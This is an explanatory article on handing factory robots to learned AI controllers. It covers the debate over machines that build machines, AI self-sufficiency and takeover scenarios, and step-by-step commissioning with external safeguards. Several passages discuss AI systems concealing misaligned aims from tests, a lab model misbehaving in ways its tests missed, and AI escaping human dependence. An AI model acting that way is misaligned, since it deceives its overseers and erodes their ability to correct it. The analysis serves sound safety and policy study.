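# Giving AI systems control of factory robots: step-by-step expansion and machines that build machines

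## Factory robots, learning systems and the question in dispute

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves tools, parts or materials in a factory. Industrial robots weld car bodies, load machine tools, assemble electronics and pack boxes. About five million were in operation in 2025. For most of their history, engineers have programmed every movement in advance. In the past few years, researchers and companies have developed software, trained on examples, that works out the movements from camera images and a written instruction.

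Robots are made in factories, so giving learning systems control of factory robots affects more than productivity. A learning system that controlled the right machines might be able to use them to make more machines, and perhaps to improve itself. People disagree about whether this is a serious danger and whether a factory owner can manage it by handing over control gradually.

### The parts of an industrial robot

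The usual definition of an industrial robot, set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more programmable axes, either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, for use in industrial automation. An axis is one independent direction of movement, typically one joint. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's international association, counts robots by this definition, so its statistics include welding arms but not conveyor belts (IFR, *Industrial robots*).

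The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes the hardware of a factory robot. The arm is a frame with joints, and an arm with at least three rotary joints can reach any point in its working space, much as a human arm can. It has a tool at its end, such as a gripper, a welding torch or a drill. Actuators, such as motors, grippers and valves, turn commands into physical motion or force. Electric motors drive most robots, while grippers often run on compressed air. Sensors turn physical quantities, such as position, light or force, into signals. Encoders in the joints measure how far each one has turned, and cameras, proximity sensors and force sensors detect what is outside the arm.

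A robot controller consists of the computer and power electronics that run the robot's program, take in its sensor signals and send commands to its motors. A "learned controller", explained below, is software that normally works through this hardware. OSHA notes that some robot controllers have enough spare capacity to run other machines as well, so access to one controller may give control of more equipment than the robot arm.

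The robot controller is the lowest of several levels of computer control in a factory. Above it, a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, typically coordinates the arm with the conveyors and clamps around it, so that the gripper does not close before a part has arrived. Higher up, a manufacturing execution system tracks orders and passes jobs to the line, and business software handles material purchases. An AI system could be installed at any of these levels. Even one that only schedules orders, without moving the arm, would determine what the plant builds.

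### From a model's output to a motor

A learned controller is software that chooses a robot's actions using patterns found in training rather than a fixed program. A robot foundation model is a large learned controller trained on many tasks and robots. It usually takes images and instructions as input and outputs movements. Most current examples are vision-language-action models, which developers make by training a model on images and text from the web, or taking one already trained that way, and then training it further on robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works in and around this field, which is less than four years old. Most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. One well-known model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot movements that people had guided by remote control.

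Kadam and Parsa treat such a model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given an observation. In simplified notation:

$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_H \mid I, \ell, q)$$

Here $I$ is the current camera images, $\ell$ is the instruction in words and $q$ is the robot's state, such as its joint positions. The output, $a_1$ to $a_H$, is an "action chunk", a run of $H$ future actions that the model produces at once. Chunks reduce the build-up of small errors that comes from predicting one action at a time.

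*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The task was for two robot arms to take a transparent bag holding a manual and a cable from a pile, put it into a cardboard box beside the main product, and press it down so that the lid would close. The researchers ran π0.5, a successor to π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, on an industrial PC with one graphics card.

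In such a cell, cameras on the arms' wrists and one on the cell's frame supply images, which the model combines with the instruction to compute a chunk of future actions. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), current models produce 10 to 50 actions per call; the surrounding software calls π0 about twice a second, and each calculation takes a tenth of a second or less.

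A model called twice a second is far too slow for the motors. The Siemens arms run on 500 commands a second, so each call has to cover 250 commands. Other software fills in the points between the model's outputs. The Siemens team describes writing such software for the remote-control rig people used to record the training examples, and a model's output needs the same treatment before it can drive the same arms. The team also had the model calculate its next chunk of movement while the arms were still carrying out the current one, and found this critical for smooth and accurate movement.

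From there, the steps are ordinary robotics. The robot controller converts each target position into an angle for every joint, compares it with the encoder readings and adjusts the current to each motor. The motors turn the joints through gears, and the cameras take new pictures for the next round. Between calls, the arm follows a plan based on an older picture, so if a bag slips, the system doesn't detect it until the next call.

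The safety controller is usually a separate device outside this chain, with duplicated circuits. The emergency-stop buttons, the switch on the cell's gate and any light curtain or laser scanner send signals to it. If someone opens the gate, the controller can cut power to the motors, which also causes spring-loaded brakes to clamp the joints. Without power, the motors cannot carry out any commands the model continues to send. This works even if the model behaves badly and no one understands why. However, the controller responds only to conditions its own sensors detect, so it would not stop an arm that was assembling the wrong thing inside a closed fence.

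Some AI systems in factories do not control a robot's movements directly. *Show-Harness* (2026) distinguishes models that output low-level robot controls from models that give a conventional controller subgoals, such as a point to grasp. Direct control tends to erode the broad knowledge a model gained from the web, and it usually requires new robot recordings for each new type of task. A model that gives subgoals keeps that knowledge, but it has no information about how the machinery carries them out, and engineers must build the link for each system. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses a narrower definition that excludes models that only select from a set of ready-made skills. The risk of those models is easier to judge because engineers can test every skill in the set, which is not possible when a model generates movements directly.

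### Programmed paths and learned control

An older version of the OSHA manual describes how a worker can program a robot by moving it. As the arm moves, the control system records the coordinates of each axis at a fixed rate, for example 60 or more times a second. In automatic mode, the robot replays the recorded path whether or not its gripper holds a part, unless an engineer has added a sensor and a rule for when the part is missing.

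The benefit of this rigidity is predictability. According to OSHA's current manual, a robot's pattern of movement is predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. Complex programs can still surprise workers because some movements occur only rarely, but the program exists as text or coordinates, and an engineer can find those movements by reading it. A learned controller's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, so the practical way to find out how it handles a crumpled bag is to test it with one.

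The Siemens trial was an exercise of this sort. The team recorded 2,535 attempts, about ten hours in total. At the factory, it began with easy conditions (few bags, well placed, contents settled to one side) and removed the restrictions over successive rounds, moving on only when the model succeeded in at least 70 percent of its tests. The final success rates were still lower than the team had hoped. In 65 percent of the failed attempts under full conditions, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23 percent the robot took more than one bag. Many failures occurred because the cameras had a poor view. The engineers had also stopped shaking the bag to settle its contents, which was useful, partly because the model has no memory and could not reproduce a repeated motion well. The trial shows how far a robot foundation model from 2025 could be from doing one narrow job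 dependably, but two weeks on site with one fixed camera layout is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

The model's weights, or parameters, stayed fixed during each set of tests, so it did not learn while it worked. Between rounds, people reviewed the recordings, discarded the faulty ones and trained a new version. A controller with fixed weights can still do unexpected things, but earlier test results still apply to it because the controller itself has not changed.

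Other methods feed the robot's own experience back into training. Kadam and Parsa describe one called RECAP, which combines human demonstrations, the robot's independent attempts and expert corrections. It trains a second model to estimate how well a task is going, then trains the controller with each action labelled by how much better or worse than expected it turned out. Developers have used it to train robots that fold laundry, make espresso and put boxes together. In the most difficult jobs, the robots failed about half as often and got through more than twice as much work in the same time. A plant that ran this process continuously would get a better controller, but would have to check after each update whether earlier tests still applied.

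The line between frozen and learning systems is not sharp. *VLRLA* (2026) presents a method in which a controller improves during use while its weights stay fixed. An added module takes in the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards, and the controller's behaviour changes as that record grows. A rule that only forbade changes to the weights would not prevent this. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), from the industry association IFR, warns that AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex and more necessary.

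### How many robots there are

The latest worldwide count, from September 2026, is in the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. It reports that the number of industrial robots in operation rose by 9 percent in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, an increase of 11 percent. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029.

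China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 percent. The next four countries, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany, together installed about 130,000. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics plants installed the most in China, 96,400, followed by car makers with 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry with 78,700. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in the country. China's share of the robots already at work is smaller, at a little over two-fifths. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports over 2 million in China at the end of 2024, out of 4,664,000 worldwide.

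These figures measure the machinery that a learned controller might one day direct, not how much of it such controllers direct now. The count does not distinguish an arm that replays a stored path from one steered by a model. The figures also provide little information about humanoid robots. China made about 12,800 of these in 2025, according to an estimate by the research institute MERICS cited by HuffPost Greece.

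### The question and four answers to it

Three terms recur in the dispute. Physical bootstrapping is an AI system's use of the machines it controls to make more or better machines, which give it further capability. Closure is the share of a production system's parts, materials, energy and instructions that the system can supply itself. Doubling time is how long a stock of machines, or its output, takes to double.

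At a steady growth rate $g$ per year, the number of robots doubles every $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years, or about every eight years at the 9 percent rate of 2025. This growth doesn't measure bootstrapping, because people order, design and pay for the robots and run most of the supply chain behind them.

The question is whether an AI system in control of factory machines could take over enough of this work to make more machines and make itself more capable, and whether adding sensors and actuators gradually keeps the risk under control. Forecasts of the robots' progress differ widely. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said the problem of general-purpose humanoid robots was a few years from being solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that September that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American's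 *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes both. Neither forecast settles the question, because a factory can automate a great deal with arms bolted to the floor.

Four answers to the question have serious defenders:

- Robots building robots is the dangerous step, because from then on growth in the number of machines could feed further growth with less and less need for human labour.
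- Control can be extended step by step, with each new sensor, actuator or permission depending on how the system behaved with the ones it had.
- The physical world will hold such machines back, through scarce parts, wear, the time that real work takes and the difficulty of handling objects.
- A dangerous AI would not need factory robots, since it could do its harm through computer networks, money and the people it persuades or pays.

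## The view that robots building robots is the dangerous step

People who hold this view think the risk changes when machines can build and maintain everything that AI systems run on. Until then AI systems need people, which limits what they can do to them. At its strongest, the case has four premises:

1. AI systems depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, so an AI that killed or disabled those people would soon stop working itself.
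2. Robots that could do this work, including building more robots, would remove the dependence.
3. Profit and rivalry between states push companies and governments to automate the whole chain, from mines to data centres.
4. Once they have done so, people can no longer check an AI, or whoever controls it, by refusing to work.

The conclusion is that the automation of robot production is the point to watch, and perhaps to prevent. Different writers defend different premises.

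### What AI systems need people for

The research group AI Impacts defends the premise about dependence in most detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that if that happened, the AI would probably lose too. Power stations need crews and spare parts, and people run the factories that make the parts. Graphics processors, the chips behind most large models, last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains, with a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. The chips could keep working for years after everyone died, but a failing power grid would stop them much sooner.

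AI Impacts argues that even if a very capable AI could work all this out for itself, it would be staking its future on untried skills unless it practiced, and people would notice the practice. An AI running its own chip plant is much easier to spot than a hidden intention. Robot hands as good as human ones wouldn't be enough, since most people have capable hands and cannot make a chip. To get help from skilled workers, the AI would have to force or persuade all the relevant ones, in many countries. A commenter on the post objected that it overstates the difficulty by ignoring partial workarounds.

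The point about visible practice is weaker than it looks, because companies would gladly run the tests themselves. Automating a chip plant is an ordinary business project, and few people would take its success as a warning.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed the end of this dependence as a milestone. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and the infrastructure that sustains them: chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The AIs count as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

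This would require robots to keep repairing and replacing power equipment, buildings and chips, and the AI population to grow. At first the AIs might fit more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, further growth would require mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and building power stations. In the long run the AIs would also have to replace materials that ran short and survive shocks such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says current systems clearly cannot do this.

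An AI could have every necessary ability and still not reach the milestone. If people were still building and maintaining power stations by hand, the AIs might not get enough robots into place after a sudden human extinction. Cotra thinks it is useful that her definition depends on deployment. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as the technology allows, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Her argument therefore relies as much on commercial pressure to automate as on AIs' present dependence on people.

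*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. These are personal judgements, and other informed people differ widely. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical and software work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She suggests two ways AI could acquire the know-how that engineers carry in their heads. Companies may train AI on engineers' tasks because doing so is profitable, or AI may learn an unfamiliar job as a newcomer would, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly and improving.

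She also considers a route other than robots, in which very capable AI systems might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. If that happened before robots could build robots, anyone watching factory robots for the dangerous step would miss it.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, sets out how robots might come to replace human labour. They describe it as rough and share it for feedback. Their scheme has three stages:

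- AI-directed human labour. Workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them from moment to moment, improves the processes of whole factories and coordinates large projects. This needs no new robots, so it could begin once AI is good enough at the thinking.
- Fully autonomous robot factories. Human bodies become the limit on output, and demand for more physical work pays for robots that can replace them.
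- Nanotechnology. Very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect a move in this direction because small things take less time to build, as bacteria show by reproducing faster than large organisms.

In the stage of autonomous factories, machines spread across many factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They would reproduce as a group, without any single robot needing to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year.

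They rely on the premises that robots can replace human labour and that incentives will bring this about. They write much less about danger. They say that a faster industrial explosion could bring an AI takeover sooner, since many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure, but do not argue for this link.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a more concrete account in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In his scenario, a company that already has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, buys car factories or partners with their owners. It converts the factories to make robots, because cars and robots probably use similar parts and materials. The factories produce mining robots, construction robots, autonomous vehicles and humanoids. The company also builds machine tools and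 ore-processing equipment so that it can build the next factories faster. At first, it pays millions of people to work in special economic zones. They need no experience, because the AI watches through their phones and tells them where each part goes. Robots later take over most of the work.

Kokotajlo expects the supply of robots to be more of a constraint than the skill to control them, because a superintelligence, as he defines it, learns from as little data as a person does. Current models need far more data, as the Siemens trial showed. His scenario describes what might happen after a very large advance in AI, so it does little to help a factory owner judge today's learned controllers.

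Cotra described a similar sequence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, the non-profit that produces the podcast on which Kokotajlo spoke. Cotra expects AI to outperform every human expert at work done on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two it might control enough machinery to make and repair its own chips.

In all these accounts, AI starts by directing human workers, and some people would lose their bargaining power from this alone. If new workers taking instructions from an AI through earpieces could do the work of a chip plant's engineers, a strike by the engineers would matter less, even though the plant would still need workers. Part of the check described in the fourth premise would therefore disappear before robots began building other robots.

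### Why companies and states would go ahead

None of this requires an AI with plans of its own. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that automating physical work would be a goal whether AI systems had taken over or people still controlled them. Davidson and Hadshar write that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort of the very rich. Cheap labour would also make new military technologies possible. If growth was fast, a country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

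Cotra adds that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, so a way to expand chip production faster would be worth a great deal. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, objected that the supply chain also includes many thousands of upstream components, which there may be less incentive to automate making. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would take over such jobs together, much as language models took on coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

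It matters a good deal whether she is right. If each trade needs its own automation project, companies seeking profit will automate the valuable parts of the chain and leave people doing the rest. AI systems would then still depend on those people, however many robots the factories produced.

Kokotajlo puts more weight on rivalry between states. In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, he says that the race will be existential if one side is racing and the other is not, and that superintelligent advisers would make this clear to governments. Some of his own evidence points the other way. His group ran many war games in which about ten people played roles such as the US president, the Chinese leadership and the heads of rival AI companies. He says there was strong demand for a deal in probably most of the games. The obstacle was each side's fear that the other would cheat in a hidden data centre.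 Role-playing is weak evidence about real governments, but it suggests that the pressure to race would ease if states could check on each other. Davidson and Hadshar also allow that people may choose not to automate physical labour fully.

### Human labour as a check

People who object to what a government or company is doing can refuse to work for it. Strikes rely on this, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. In a 2026 note on robotics, Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly named Open Philanthropy, says that AI now causes physical harm mostly through people's actions, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. An autonomous army that maintained itself would face far fewer obstacles.

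Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that in the future, "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." If a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their best few systems, the values of about ten minds would decide almost everything. This part of the argument applies even if AI is obedient, because a small group of people with obedient AI and enough robots could ignore everyone else's refusal to work as easily as disobedient AI could.

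The check is already imperfect, because it works only when people know what they are contributing to and agree to stop. Coefficient Giving notes that AI systems have persuaded some users to act for them, including people who had come to believe that a system was sentient. AI systems could probably get far more help by paying ordinary wages. Refusing also becomes harder as people come to rely on automated production for food and electricity. They could become unable in practice to withdraw their labour well before robots could do every job.

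### How much follows from self-sufficiency

Cotra's argument works best as a claim about extinction: AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would destroy themselves too. She does not extend it to takeover, because she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

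Coefficient Giving cites her for a stronger claim, that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any "durable" takeover. Her post does not support this, and history gives some reason to doubt it. Slave-owning societies lasted for centuries even though the owners depended on the people they controlled. Catastrophes short of a takeover would require even less self-sufficiency. Coefficient Giving itself says that a robotic system able to attack world leaders, or to run biological laboratories autonomously, might already pose a catastrophic risk, and such a system would not have to build other robots.

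In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages that the automation of a sector might pass through. At "adequacy", machines can just about produce something without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She writes that at supremacy in AI production, when every country relies on a fully automated military, takeover would be trivial for AI systems if they wanted it. That stage is well past bare self-sufficiency. Together, her two posts imply that serious danger could begin before robots can sustain AI without people, and could keep growing long afterwards, so it is hard to single out the first self-building factory as the dangerous step.

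Being able to multiply also doesn't give a system a reason to harm anyone. According to The Sociable, a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, listed four things an AI would need to threaten human extinction: the objective of causing it, integration with key cyber-physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Self-building factories would help with survival and perhaps with access to physical systems, but they would not supply the objective. RAND's Michael Vermeer argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to bring about than many people believe.

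Dependence on people restrains an AI only if it plans ahead. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument assumes long-term goals, since a system without them has no reason to protect its own power supply. Such a system would also have less reason to seize resources or get rid of people. AI Impacts still does not rule out that such a system might kill people anyway, and points out that some humans commit murder-suicide.

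The argument therefore needs another premise, that AI systems will have aims in conflict with human interests. Kokotajlo accepts this premise, saying in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. His main worry is that a capable system with the wrong aims could conceal them until it no longer needed to, so tests would not reveal the problem in time. This is a claim about training and testing, and it would apply equally to a system with no robots. Robot factories would make the results of such a failure worse and harder to reverse, without making the failure more likely.

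### What holders of the view propose

Cotra mainly wants better measurement. In the Cotra and Lee debate, she calls for a detailed map of the AI production chain that shows which tasks people do and which tasks robots do, and a running count of the people the chain still needs. She would also track the quality of robot hands and how many humanoid robots factories produce. On the podcast, she asked for similar monitoring of AI use among chip designers, chip makers and the makers of their equipment. She also suggests watching for signs that an AI system is trying to become more self-sufficient, because one that was trying to take over would probably do so.

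Coefficient Giving offers funding for work on these subjects. It asks whether there is a way to strengthen AI systems' reliance on people, and how monitoring and shutdown would work with robots, but leaves both questions open. One way to strengthen this reliance could be to reserve some essential jobs, such as repairing power stations, for human workers. The incentives in the third premise would work against this, since each reserved job would add to costs and a rival country might not reserve its own.

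In *AI 2040* (July 2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. They do not try to preserve human labour as a check. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan, AI companies make their research transparent, other companies and countries catch up, and governments use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built under it, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one.

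Robots do much of the physical work in this scenario, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. For protection, the plan relies on inspecting data centres and spreading AI among many owners. The team considers inspection feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. They put the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

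## The view that control should be extended step by step

Supporters of gradual expansion think people can learn to control advanced AI while using it. If so, there would be little need to delay it until 2040. A plant's operators give a learned controller a small amount of control, watch the results, and then give it more or take some back. Nobody has to settle in advance whether AI is safe, because each step provides evidence for the next decision.

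The fullest defence of this approach is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. The paper mentions factory robots only in passing, but much of its argument applies to them.

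### What tests miss

One example is a hospital tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records this gave the answer away, but on a ward the prescription came too late to help predict sepsis. Further tests on the same records would have repeated the mistake. A robot controller could fail similarly if it relied on something a simulator always supplies, such as even lighting.

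Self-driving cars show how evidence from use builds up. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, completed a similar loop in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow pace wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is poor.

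Supporters of this view also cite factory history. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how people worked. If learned controllers need similar changes, regulators and engineers will have time to learn. However, a robot that fits into an existing cell needs much less reorganisation, so the delay may be shorter than it was for electricity.

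In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, Narayanan makes a further argument about what happens when a safeguard fails. He thinks people who have dealt with weak systems will have built up an "immune system" of defences that they can strengthen as AI improves. If a ban prevented all small failures and then broke down, people with no such experience would have to face a strong system.

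### Limits outside the software

In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to it. The system then can't remove them by improving its own design. They borrow several such limits from safety engineering and computer security:

- A fail-safe puts a machine into a safe state when something goes wrong, as a robot's brakes do when the power is cut.
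- A circuit breaker stops operations when a measurement passes a set limit. Stock markets adopted new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. A robot cell could stop itself after three dropped parts in an hour.
- Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A packing robot's controller needs no purchasing account and no connection to the robots in the next hall.
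- Reversible actions let people undo a mistake. A plant can keep the old robot program, and workers who know how to run it, until the new controller has proved itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer regular audits, together with monitoring that alerts someone when behaviour is unexpected. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person either to approve actions without checking them or to slow the plant so much that it loses to a less careful competitor.

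A fenced robot arm suits this approach well because it can only hit things within its reach, and people can easily see when it drops a part. A system that schedules orders has no such boundary, and its errors might spread through a month of production before anyone noticed. A fence also doesn't restrict a controller's network connections or what happens to the products.

A plant can easily take control back from an AI system only while it has another way to run production. If it has scrapped the old equipment and dismissed the workers, switching the system off means stopping production, and managers will be reluctant to do that over a minor fault.

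### Commissioning a robot cell

Commissioning is the work of putting new equipment into service. Suppose a plant wants a robot arm with a learned controller to pick rough metal castings out of a bin and load them into a machine tool. The arm stands behind a fence, and opening the gate stops it. The plant might proceed as follows, with thresholds that are only illustrative:

1. Simulation. The controller runs a virtual copy of the cell, with castings in thousands of random positions. Engineers look for collisions and for movements the arm can't make. They move on after 10,000 runs without a collision, once they can explain every earlier one. The simulator won't tell them much about how an oily casting slips in the gripper.
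2. Dry run. The real arm moves with the machine tool switched off. Engineers compare its positions with the simulated ones and check that the emergency stop and the gate switch halt it within the expected distance. A programmed robot can do this with an empty bin. A learned controller may behave oddly if it has never seen an empty bin, so the engineers use foam dummies. They move on when the positions match and every stop has worked.
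3. Reduced speed. The arm handles real castings at no more than 250 millimetres a second, the ceiling that ISO's robot safety standard sets for manual operation at reduced speed. If its normal speed is one metre a second, it now has a sixteenth of the energy in a collision, since energy rises with the square of speed. Engineers move on when the arm places castings accurately and they know the cause of every failed grasp. They still don't know whether a casting will swing loose at full speed.
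4. Supervised production. The arm works at full speed on real orders. An operator stands outside the fence with a stop button, and inspectors measure every finished part. The plant moves on after a fixed number of cycles without a serious fault, spread over several shifts and several batches of castings.
5. Full production. One operator looks after several cells, and inspectors check samples. The plant keeps counting dropped parts and unplanned stops, and too many of either return the cell to supervised production. A new version of the controller also goes back to an earlier stage.

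How many cycles are enough depends on how rare a fault the plant wants to rule out. Suppose each cycle has the same independent probability $p$ of a serious fault, and the cell completes $n$ cycles without one. The highest value of $p$ that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A robot cell that runs one cycle a minute completes 3,000 cycles in 50 hours. If none of them goes seriously wrong, that supports a claim that fewer than 1 cycle in 1,000 will. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 cycles without a serious fault, or about seven months of continuous running. Hardly any plant would run a cell that long without selling what it made, so evidence about rare faults has to come from production.

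The formula also assumes that the controller and its conditions stay the same. A plant that retrained the controller every month would never collect seven months of evidence about any one version.

### Iterative deployment

AI developers also expand the use of their systems gradually, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive at a single moment. It therefore treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and says the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system."

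OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The company paused access after the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

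This is the sequence that gradual expansion calls for, though the only account of it comes from the company itself. The failures came after the model had passed its tests, so the first step has to be one where an unexpected failure would do little harm. Monitoring whole sequences of actions matters for robots too, because an arm can build the wrong product even if each movement is allowed.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans.

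OpenAI, which closed its robotics division in 2020, is also returning to robotics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, the robots will first help specialists build infrastructure, and the company hopes that everyone will eventually have a personal one. Trained specialists can probably handle a faulty robot better than a family can, so starting with them makes sense for preventing injuries. But if the infrastructure includes data centres, the robots' first work will make AI less dependent on human labour.

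OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* suggests which safety methods the company has in mind. The company asks for experience with standards such as ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, and with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The advertisement does not specify what test result would make the company hold a robot back.

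### What a ban would give up

Robots can take over work that injures people, such as lifting heavy castings or welding in fumes, and they can raise output. Programmed robots already do a good deal of this where parts arrive in the same position every time. A ban on learned controllers would leave those robots in place, but it would prevent learned controllers from taking on jobs that fixed programs handle badly, such as sorting mixed bins or packing soft bags. The Siemens trial suggests that some of these gains are still a way off. The plant would lose less from a delay than from a permanent ban, because it would go without the benefits only while it waited.

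Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions can also reduce safety. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, only their researchers have the access that safety research needs, and many products share the same flaws. In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan adds that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions over speculative risks that nobody can quantify.

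He and Kapoor think clear regulation can speed up adoption. After the US aviation regulator set rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Rules for commissioning learned controllers might have a similar effect, since plant owners would know what evidence they needed.

### Whether faults appear in time

Gradual expansion works only if faults appear while the stakes are still low, and if people report them and then pause the expansion. Each step must also have a small effect, and a change that looks small may have a large one. For example, connecting a controller to a network may take minutes and give it access to a whole plant.

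Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail early. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They write that a system "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" before it controlled anything important.

Step-by-step expansion is a good answer to the fear of a system that takes orders too literally, but a weaker answer to Kokotajlo's worry about a capable system that conceals its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem," though an important one, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Cotra doubts that people can rely on other AI systems for this, because systems that shared the wrong aims might cooperate with each other.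 Narayanan replies that if there is no early warning, the most likely reason is that people weren't measuring the right things.

There is more agreement about the next few years. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo is part of that team. They all expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that AI is reliable. They also agree that people should "treat every AI system as possibly misaligned" and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They disagree about much stronger AI. The *AI 2027* team expects controls outside the model to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

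*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that effects may arrive gradually only at first, in which case years of smooth expansion would be poor evidence about what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In the joint statement, they agree that their view will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people can do arrives within the next decade. In their follow-up essay, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

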